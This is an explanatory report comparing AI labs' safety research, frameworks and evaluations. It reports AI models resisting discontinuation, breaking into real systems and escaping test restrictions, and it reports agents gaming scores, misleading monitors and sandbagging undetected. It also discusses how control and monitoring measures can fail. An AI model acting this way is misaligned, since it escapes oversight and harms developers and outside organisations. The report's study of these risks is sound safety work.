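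For the second line of defence, the lab needs to know whether a model could escape its controls. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues developed five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). Stealth is the ability to get round oversight, and situational awareness is a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. A model that lacks both is very unlikely to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims. None of the models they tested reached a worrying level of either. Korbak and colleagues cite this work to support their view that AI systems in 2025 were unlikely to copy their own weights out of a lab unnoticed.

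This argument usefully avoids the need to know a model's goals. But it no longer holds once models are capable enough to pass the tests, and it assumes that they perform as well as they can. OpenAI's finding that Astra can deliberately underperform without detection weakens that assumption, since such a model could fail the stealth tests on purpose.

Readable reasoning would make such a failure easier to spot. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models have to reveal their reasoning when a task is difficult enough. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two easy ways to track whether this remains true. Another model grades the reasoning for legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it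 includes).

### Anthropic's flawed models and audits

Anthropic tests whether its audits work by using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game in which three of four teams found the model's hidden objective. The team that failed could only send prompts to the model and had no access to its weights or training data. This result supports giving outside assessors more access than ordinary users have.

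Researchers use Petri, an open-source tool released in 2025, to audit ordinary models on a larger scale. It puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke misaligned behaviour and scores the results. But after Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests make a repeat easier to detect, but audits could still miss other kinds of failure.

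Anthropic has also begun to study the risks from interacting AI systems, a gap in the labs' research that Delaney and colleagues noted. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), Anthropic compared teams of AI agents with single agents and found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned. A lab that tests only one agent at a time could therefore underestimate the risk from the systems it uses.

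### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's most ambitious recent project is close to what OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned, an AI system that does alignment research. In April, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied Claude to a problem in scalable oversight, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce known faults in other models.

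They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. Two others, hallucination and social bias, fall largely outside research on large-scale harm. For each fault, the experiment worked as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results.
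3. A monitor read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a more capable model.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their scores and tried again.

As in OpenAI's weak-to-strong study, the score was the share of a gap that the training closed, here the gap between the original model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each fault and combined the scores with a geometric mean. With two tests, a method that closes 90% of the gap on one and 40% on the other scores 60%, the square root of the product. A zero on any test makes the combined score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only one test. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

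Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents reduced all ten faults, closing 26% to 96% of the gap. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri's simulated conversations, the resulting models did better than the originals on almost every fault. These results make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to exploit particular tests.

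#### Why the human comparison is not a contest

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours with five agents running in parallel, or about 32 hours of agent work.

The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down a method, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents could repeatedly see a score, correct mistakes and try again, but the human researchers couldn't. This mattered most when a good idea also damaged other abilities. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check for such damage and scored above zero. The researchers might have fixed some of those problems if they had been able to test and revise their methods.

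Chance also helped the agents' results. The result for each fault was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be above that method's true score. If all 150 methods had a true score of 50%, random variation alone would put the best one above 50%.

The headline figures for deception exaggerate the difference further. The best methods from several automated runs closed an average of 85% of the gap, while the 20% figure for six human researchers is the average of all their proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human one, so the best human proposal must have closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

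Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. The low cost of agents makes this attractive, since an agent used about $4 of model time an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results, so people may contribute more by deciding what to measure than by suggesting methods.

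#### What the agents cannot yet do

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best method used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that a weaker model could help to align its successor. However, Sonnet chose its method using the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final score. The audit also covered only the ten faults, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet could replace the rest of Anthropic's training.

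Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated the tests or tried to mislead the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the researchers found them partly by reading the agents' reasoning, and this check would be less reliable if Claude's reasoning became as hard to monitor as Astra's.

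Honest mistakes could be harder to find than cheating. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A lab would then wrongly believe that its next model was aligned, even if no agent had tried to sabotage the research. The danger is greatest for problems without a clear test of success. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this danger by choosing faults that researchers already know how to measure, so their study provides little evidence about whether agents could find an unknown fault or solve scalable oversight.

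The table gives one recent example of each lab's work in each direction. An empty cell does not mean the lab does no such research.

| Research direction | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with deliberate flaws | *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) | Study of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o (2025) | |
| Tests and audits for misalignment | Petri (2025) | *How we measure alignment* | *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) |
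| Training models to behave better | Chen and colleagues (2026) | Anti-scheming study (2025) | *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) |
| Readable reasoning | *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) | *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) | *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) |
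| Scalable oversight | *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) | | *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) |
| Risks from interacting AI systems | *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) | | |

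## Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI compete with the three leading labs but publish far less safety research. The Future of Life Institute counted 127 safety papers, of which 9 came from Meta and none from xAI. However, Meta tests its strongest models for extreme risks and publishes detailed results. xAI has published several versions of its safety rules but little evidence that it has enough staff to apply them.

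### Meta's teams and safety framework

Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's Muse models, also has its own safety staff. The preparedness and AI security teams that Meta identified to the Future of Life Institute wrote the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026.

They work under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The process has four steps:

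1. Experts describe catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them.
2. Staff test whether the model would "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios, typically using a version without safeguards.
3. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign a risk level.
4. Staff add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. The two officials then decide whether to ask for more work or approve the release.

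A model rated "moderate or lower" needs no special safeguards against these scenarios. Meta can release a model rated "high" only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. If a model is rated "critical", Meta must also bring the risk under control before continuing development.

For loss of control, Meta looks for failures in people's ability to assess a model before release and to monitor it afterwards. A model might, for example, behave differently in tests or disable the system that monitors it. Most loss-of-control disasters would probably require both kinds of failure, so Meta looks for these rather than trying to list every possible disaster. Testers can measure such failures today, though they could miss a danger that arises in some other way.

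The chief AI officer must also give the director enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" risk assessment. Meta gives no figures, so outsiders would find this promise even harder to check than OpenAI's 20% pledge. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with a more detailed framework but recommended measurable thresholds. At present, much depends on how the two officials interpret "substantially contribute".

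### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Before adding safeguards, Meta rated it "high" risk for chemical and biological weapons because tests couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make such a weapon. The company then trained it to refuse dangerous requests and began monitoring for people who repeatedly tried to misuse it. With these safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable.

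The table shows some of Meta's results. The biology figure for Muse Spark is for the released system, including its safeguards.

| Test | Better score | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous biology requests | Higher | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| Honesty under pressure to lie | Higher | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
| Jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks | Lower | 9.0 | 59.0 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
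| Jailbreaks by an attacker who adapts over several messages | Lower | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| Carrying out harmful tasks with several steps | Lower | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| Misaligned behaviour as an agent | Lower | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

Muse Spark refused dangerous biology requests most reliably, but it was worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude at resisting persistent attackers. The most worrying result for alignment is in the last row: in controlled scenarios, the model sometimes acted to preserve itself and resisted being discontinued. Meta considered this acceptable but worth monitoring. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored zero, but this could be partly because they recognised the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

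Apollo Research found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model it had examined before. Meta then looked for effects of this awareness on the model's behaviour and found them in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model. In the dangerous-capability tests, the model almost never wrote that it was being tested, which is some reassurance, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Meta acknowledges that it can't rule out that a model could be clever enough to make its whole set of results look believable.

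Meta rated the risks from cyberattacks and loss of control "moderate or lower", partly because Muse Spark wasn't very capable in these areas. It solved 65% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with the 93% Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. It also struggled to pursue a hidden goal without getting worse at its main task. Because the ratings rely partly on these weaknesses, they may not hold for the next model. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gave the same ratings to a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again rated loss of control "moderate or lower".

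A month later, a Meta model reportedly got onto the internet during a misconfigured cybersecurity test and exploited a flaw in a real outside service. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* links the incident to that model. The incident shows that a model can cause real damage during the tests meant to make it safe. It is not evidence that Meta is unusually careless, because Anthropic and OpenAI had similar accidents in 2026.

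#### Why so much testing produces few papers

The Muse Spark report is more than 150 pages long, but the Future of Life Institute excludes model cards from its count of papers, so the report probably adds nothing to Meta's total. Meta also relied heavily on tests that others had designed. One came from Google DeepMind's work on stealth. Another, PropensityBench, came from researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale AI, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*.

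Borrowing tests saves work and makes the results easier to compare, but it also means that a company can examine its own models thoroughly while contributing few new methods. This helps explain how Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's index with only nine papers. When Meta announced the reports, it promised to disclose where its evaluations fell short, and the Muse Spark report describes several weaknesses. Other labs can learn from these even if nobody counts the report as research.

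### Meta's case for openness

Meta argues that publishing a model's weights contributes to safety because outsiders can then inspect and test the model independently, which Meta believes will improve risk evaluation across the field. The company also shares safety tools, including classifiers that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. Mistral, which also publishes its models' weights, made a similar defence after its own poor grade, telling Axios that independently examined models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

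The argument has some merit, because a count of a lab's own papers leaves out other people's research that its models make possible. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues could check their results on Llama 3.1 because Meta had published its weights.

It is much weaker for Muse Spark. At launch, Meta offered the underlying technology only to selected partners in a private preview and said it intended an open release in the future, according to AllMind's *Introducing Muse Spark*. Outsiders therefore can't examine the awareness of tests that Apollo found so striking in the model. Anthropic's researchers suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by editing its activations, but nobody can try the same on Muse Spark unless Meta gives them access. The Llama models are still useful for developing interpretability methods, but they are poor substitutes for studying behaviour that appears mainly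 in stronger models.

Meta's test results also give it a reason to keep the model closed. Anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, and Meta can't monitor what people do with it on their own computers. A model that is "high" risk without those safeguards would be hard to release openly under Meta's framework. Meta could still let vetted outside researchers study the model's activations on Meta's computers.

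### xAI's changing safety rules

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework for future models and promised an update within three months, but the next version came after six months. In the meantime, the company released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported in July.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August, set two numerical limits for releasing a model:

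- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

xAI's plan for preventing misuse was fairly specific. The company worked with outside experts to identify critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, such as obtaining restricted materials, and used filters to block help with them. Its plan for loss of control was much less detailed. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on AI Lab Watch, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The post reported that xAI had not replied.

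The limit on dishonesty was also generous, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. If xAI scores MASK as Meta does, Muse Spark, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would all have passed easily, though Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed. But meeting even a much stricter limit wouldn't show whether a model would sabotage its developers' work or try to escape their control.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept both limits when the company revised its rules in December to comply with a new California law. Both had disappeared by 30 June 2026, when xAI (2026) published a version without numerical limits or named benchmarks. The company now promises to proceed only if it judges the risks "acceptable".

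The new rules are broader in other ways. They add harmful manipulation to the list of risks, require a full risk assessment at least once a year, and make evaluations a condition of public release. The Future of Life Institute had complained that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. The new rules make that link in principle, but outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed a limit that xAI hasn't published. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so xAI's grade doesn't reflect the revision.

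xAI also changed its assessment of cyberattacks. In 2025, it reported that its models were less capable than professional hackers. A year later, it acknowledged that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help. It still describes loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative", while listing scalable oversight and training against deception among its precautions.

### Who works on safety at xAI

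For most of 2025, xAI's team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had only two or three people, according to two sources quoted in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. Mentat also estimates xAI's safety staff at two or three, but that figure may come from the Post, so it may not be independent confirmation.

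xAI also lost much of its safety leadership. Three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in December 2025 that they were leaving. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left two months later, which meant that half of the 12 founders had gone, Fortune (2026) reported. In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

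Some former employees give a harsher account. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to speed up the company's work. Another former employee, the engineer Devin Kim, is suing xAI, alleging that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). No court finding supports his claim so far.

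The institute's finding of "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" is consistent with the reporting, though xAI didn't answer the questionnaire. xAI began recruiting more safety staff in early 2026, after Grok produced a wave of sexualised images of real people. One vacancy was for someone to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to child safety. Most of this work is product moderation rather than research on extreme risks.

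xAI appears to have given no direct public reply to the institute's finding. After the merger, Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported improvements to Grok's safety in September. Better safeguards would benefit users, but they don't show that xAI has built a research team.

### Beliefs, commercial pressure and late entry

xAI's lack of safety research is hard to explain by disbelief in the danger. In 2017, Musk wrote that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea", and he later called for a pause in its development, as Fortune (2023) recalled when he launched the company. His beliefs about the remedy may matter more. If the former employee is right that he sees safety measures as censorship, he could fear superintelligence and still resist much of what other labs do about current models. That would not explain why xAI publishes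 nothing on interpretability, though, since examining a model's activations doesn't restrict what it can say.

The evidence of commercial pressure is better for xAI. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Musk promoted a measure of the seconds users spent talking to Grok, while the company loosened its limits on sexual content and ignored internal warnings. Their sources include internal documents and more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X. Most of this evidence concerns harm from current products, so it only indirectly explains the lack of research on extreme risks. But xAI left its safety team at two or three people while it tried to attract users, so it probably had few people to spare for research.

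xAI's late entry is a weaker excuse for its lack of safety papers. It started in 2023 and had to catch up with established rivals, which may have made the commercial pressure worse. But Anthropic, founded in 2021, published seven safety papers in 2023, when it was about two years old, while xAI had published none by the end of May 2026, when it was almost three.

A late start on safety seems to explain Meta's low output of safety research somewhat better than the alternatives do. Meta has published AI research for more than a decade, but it had no qualifying safety papers in 2023, and its detailed testing of Muse Spark dates only from 2026. Commercial pressure probably affects its choices, but Anthropic and OpenAI face such pressure too and publish much more safety research. Dismissal of extreme risks doesn't fit Meta's current position, since it plans for loss of control and rated its own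 model "high" risk. If the late start is the reason, Meta's output should grow as its new teams become established, but its yearly counts are still too small and uneven to show a trend.

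## Chinese developers

Chinese AI companies publish even less safety research than Meta, by the Future of Life Institute's count. But company papers are a poorer guide to safety research in China than in the United States, because universities and state-backed institutes do much of China's research on extreme risks. The Chinese government also plays a larger role in deciding what safety work companies do.

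### What the companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute graded three Chinese developers in its 2026 index. The grade for current harms draws on safety benchmarks and past incidents, and the grade for risk assessment covers dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing.

| Developer | Safety staff | Safety papers | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Safety Center, with 10 or more technical staff | 0 | C- | F |
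| Alibaba | Two teams of unknown size | 4 | C- | F |
| DeepSeek | None identified | 0 | D- | F |

Z.ai described its Safety Center as a team for immediate product safety, but it reported that its rules for using models inside the company cover more extreme risks, including scheming, automated AI research and cyberattacks. It keeps records of internal use for at least 30 days and analyses them for unexpected behaviour. It also said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and had held an emergency drill in the past year.

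Z.ai said it had a written policy of telling regulators if a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk, while OpenAI said it had no such policy. But Z.ai has published no safety framework, so outsiders can't tell where the threshold is or how the company tests for it. Wagner and Lindblad reported in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, that Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in September 2026. A staged release can give a company time to find problems before everyone has the model.

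Alibaba has safety staff in both the Qwen team, which builds its models, and the company-wide security team. The institute's reviewers thought Alibaba's models did better than expected on safety benchmarks, and that the company disclosed more than its peers about its models' misaligned tendencies. They also credited Alibaba with responding properly after one of its AI agents acted without permission. Alibaba got its F for risk assessment because it has published so little about tests for dangerous capabilities.

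DeepSeek has published some safety work despite its count of zero. Its paper on the R1 model, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, included a safety evaluation covering standard benchmarks, several languages and jailbreaks. DeepSeek judged the model's built-in safety to be moderate, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when a separate risk-control system screened conversations. People who download the weights and run the model themselves get no such screening unless they add it. DeepSeek also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable plans for making explosives.

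The tally would probably miss such an evaluation because R1's paper was mainly about capabilities. The tally also ended too early to include recent work. In October 2026, Wagner and Lindblad described how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking, in which AI agents earn high scores in training by cheating instead of doing the task. This work is closer to alignment research than a jailbreak test is, because a model that reward hacks has learned an aim its developers did not intend.

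The institute did not grade Moonshot, Tencent or ByteDance, so they have no comparable figures. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has reportedly created a department for AI data and safety that ranks alongside its main model-building team. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes mostly data work, such as finding and cleaning training material. The department grew out of a data team and may do little safety research despite its name. Wagner and Lindblad report that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had limited their use for cyberattacks by late October.

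### Research outside the companies

Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and Singapore, found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) attributes a substantial share of them to 11 research groups. The papers' subjects included unlearning, the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and whether models seek power.

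By comparison, the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's tally together published 40 safety papers in 2024, or about three a month. The two counts use different rules, so they don't show that China produces more safety research than the Western labs. But Alibaba published only one of those 40 papers and the other Chinese companies none, so most of the papers Concordia AI found probably came from universities and institutes.

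Foreign readers can also miss some of the work because it is in Chinese. For example, ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI, covered a safety report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed institute. In July 2025, CAICT had tested 15 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families and rated their risks. Its later benchmark added tests for deception and loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

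China has no single equivalent of the UK's AI Security Institute. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of institutes that divide up the work. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds many of the technical tools for testing models. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and an institute at Tsinghua University, also in Beijing, focus on which risks to test for and what international standards should require. The Beijing Institute also has its own benchmark, ForesightSafety Bench, as part of research that extends to catastrophic risks.

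#### How Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models

Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own large models, which gives its staff experience that outside testers often lack. For example, they can study how a model changes during training or how safety training affects its other abilities. The laboratory's OpenCompass system runs hundreds of benchmarks on open and closed models, so researchers can compare successive generations. A separate programme, AI45, includes research on interpretability and robot safety.

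In 2025, the laboratory published a roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, noted that the findings resembled those of Western labs.

The researchers set two thresholds for each risk. Crossing the "yellow line", an early warning, meant a model needed stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Crossing the "red line" meant the risk was intolerable, and developers would have to suspend work on the model or its release. No model crossed a red line, but models crossed the yellow line for several kinds of risk.

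| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI research without human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Copying itself | Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line |
| Deception and scheming | Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line |

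In the last row, the testers treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, as Meta did when it rated Muse Spark "high". But Meta tested its own model and could delay the release, while most of the models in the Shanghai study belonged to other developers.

Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve those models. It can test an open model as soon as the weights are public, but by then anyone else can use the model. The laboratory also has a conflict of interest, because it may evaluate models that compete with its own.

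The 2025 results are also too old to be reassuring about current models. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* in The Straits Times.

### What Chinese rules require

A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must generally carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The rules date from 2023 and focus on prohibited, harmful and politically sensitive output. According to Lingua Sinica's *china chatbot 26*, a substantial part of the regulator's model testing measures agreement with the Communist Party's definitions of safety.

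These rules give companies a strong reason to pay for filters and jailbreak defences, since they may be unable to launch a product without them. Companies have much less reason to study whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model could still pass a test of its political answers. Z.ai's Safety Center, which focuses on product safety, is consistent with these incentives.

Graylin and colleagues likewise report that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. They based this on conversations around a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, so it is better evidence of common attitudes than of what any one company does.

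Preparing a model for content tests evidently does not make it safe in other ways. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Content controls could help with extreme risks if the same defences also blocked instructions for weapons or cyberattacks.

#### The industry commitments

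DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all signed the *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments*, a set of voluntary promises coordinated by a Chinese industry alliance. China Daily reports that 17 companies have signed. The signatories promise to prepare for security incidents, to tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and risks, and to join international discussions of safety. Concordia AI reports that 13 firms have also made commitments about AI agents.

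One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed the earlier promises as "generic". None of the three companies has turned them into a published framework with its own thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether a release broke a promise. Without thresholds, the promises are also weaker than Meta's rules, which at least specify what should happen at each level of risk.

#### The governance framework

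Government guidance deals with extreme risks more directly. TC260, a national standards committee guided by the CAC, has published a new version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* each September since 2024. Research institutes and companies helped prepare the latest version, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

| Version | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A future AI system might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control |
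| 2025 | This could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle |
| 2026 | Current models have refused to shut down, hidden their abilities in tests and broken into real systems |

The 2025 version also introduced five levels of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious". TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control partly as a present problem. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or attacked outside systems to improve a test score. It also warns that AI may develop faster than people can predict or control as models begin to improve themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also study these dangers.

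However, the framework does not require companies to study them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the 2025 version as non-binding, though it could be an early sign of future standards and regulations. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* notes that China's first national standards on AI security focused on current harms instead of frontier risks. The think tank that tested coding models also considered loss of control a medium-to-low priority for government, because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

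China's rules for AI agents are becoming stricter. In May 2026, three government bodies told developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said would be the first of its kind in the world. Measures issued in April also require companies to have ethics committees that review AI projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

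### The charge of "complete passivity"

The Future of Life Institute made the same criticism of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. In its view, a company shows "complete passivity" if it leaves the dangers of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance. It urged all three to do proactive safety research and publish safety frameworks. It also thought their grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership.

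One possible reply is that governments, not companies, should decide how safe AI has to be. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun argued that no single country or company could develop effective solutions alone, and called for well-calibrated regulation and stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. He was responding to warnings from American AI researchers rather than to the institute (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026)).

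This reply is somewhat persuasive because a law applies to every competitor, and a company can't weaken or drop it when it becomes expensive, as four American developers did with their pledges to pause. A Chinese company that had made a similar pledge might well have done the same.

But the argument works only if the state requires the necessary research. China has demanding rules on content, but companies can still meet most of their obligations on loss of control without studying whether a model would deceive its testers or sabotage its developers' work. Regulators also need technical research before they can write useful rules. State-backed institutes can do much of it, but the developer has the best access to a model during training, when faults are easiest to correct.

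Several people at the Shanghai conference said American restrictions on chip exports left Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing. The shortage is real, and Graylin and colleagues report that engineers must also spend time adapting models to domestic chips. This may explain why Chinese labs do fewer large evaluations. It explains less well why DeepSeek and Z.ai have no qualifying papers, because researchers can do much interpretability work on small models.

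The other main defence of these companies is that they publish their models' weights. The Future of Life Institute itself acknowledges that this gives outsiders "de facto deep access", which Anthropic and OpenAI reserve for a few partners. For example, Nanda's team tested Anthropic's theory of a shared workspace on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse an intrusion by OpenAI's agents after finding more tightly restricted American models less useful.

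Open weights also make some risks harder to control. TC260 points out that users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, and that a developer can't repair every copy at once. It also criticizes closed models, partly because outsiders struggle to check their safety mechanisms. Thorough testing before release could reduce the danger of an open model while keeping many of the benefits of openness. If a developer relies on outsiders to find the problems, it may learn about them too late to withdraw the model.

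The defence will also weaken if Chinese companies keep their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. Graylin and colleagues cite reports from July 2026 that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. By the end of October, Wagner and Lindblad had written about new controls, but they did not expect these to end open-weight releases.

Chinese developers have published very little research on loss of control, and the law does not yet require them to do more, so the criticism of "complete passivity" is largely fair in this area. It is too harsh on Z.ai if the company's account of its monitoring and emergency drills is accurate, and it overlooks DeepSeek's work on reward hacking. The mandatory standard for agents could change this. If it requires developers to test for deception and sabotage before release, companies will need staff who can run such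 tests, and they will have to do research themselves even if they continue to leave safety to the state.

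## Whether the labs' safety bets are diversified

Safety research can depend too heavily on a few labs or on a few methods. In 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all investing in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which left much of interpretability research dependent on whether one method worked, even though three labs funded it. If a single lab instead funded interpretability, debate and AI control, the research would cover several methods, but one budget cut could end all of it.

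### If one lab stopped publishing

A simple way to test how much safety research depends on particular labs is to remove each lab's papers in turn from the Future of Life Institute's tally of 127 safety papers and count how many remain.

| Lab removed | Papers left | Share of papers lost | Largest share lost in a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 81 | 36% | 49% (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 87 | 31% | 59% (2023) |
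| OpenAI | 99 | 22% | 30% (2024) |

Whichever lab left, nearly two-thirds of the papers from the whole period would remain, but the effective number of labs would fall from about 3.5 to 2.5 or 2.6. Dependence on one lab is greater in single years than over the whole period, and the lab whose exit would cause the largest loss has changed from Google DeepMind to Anthropic.

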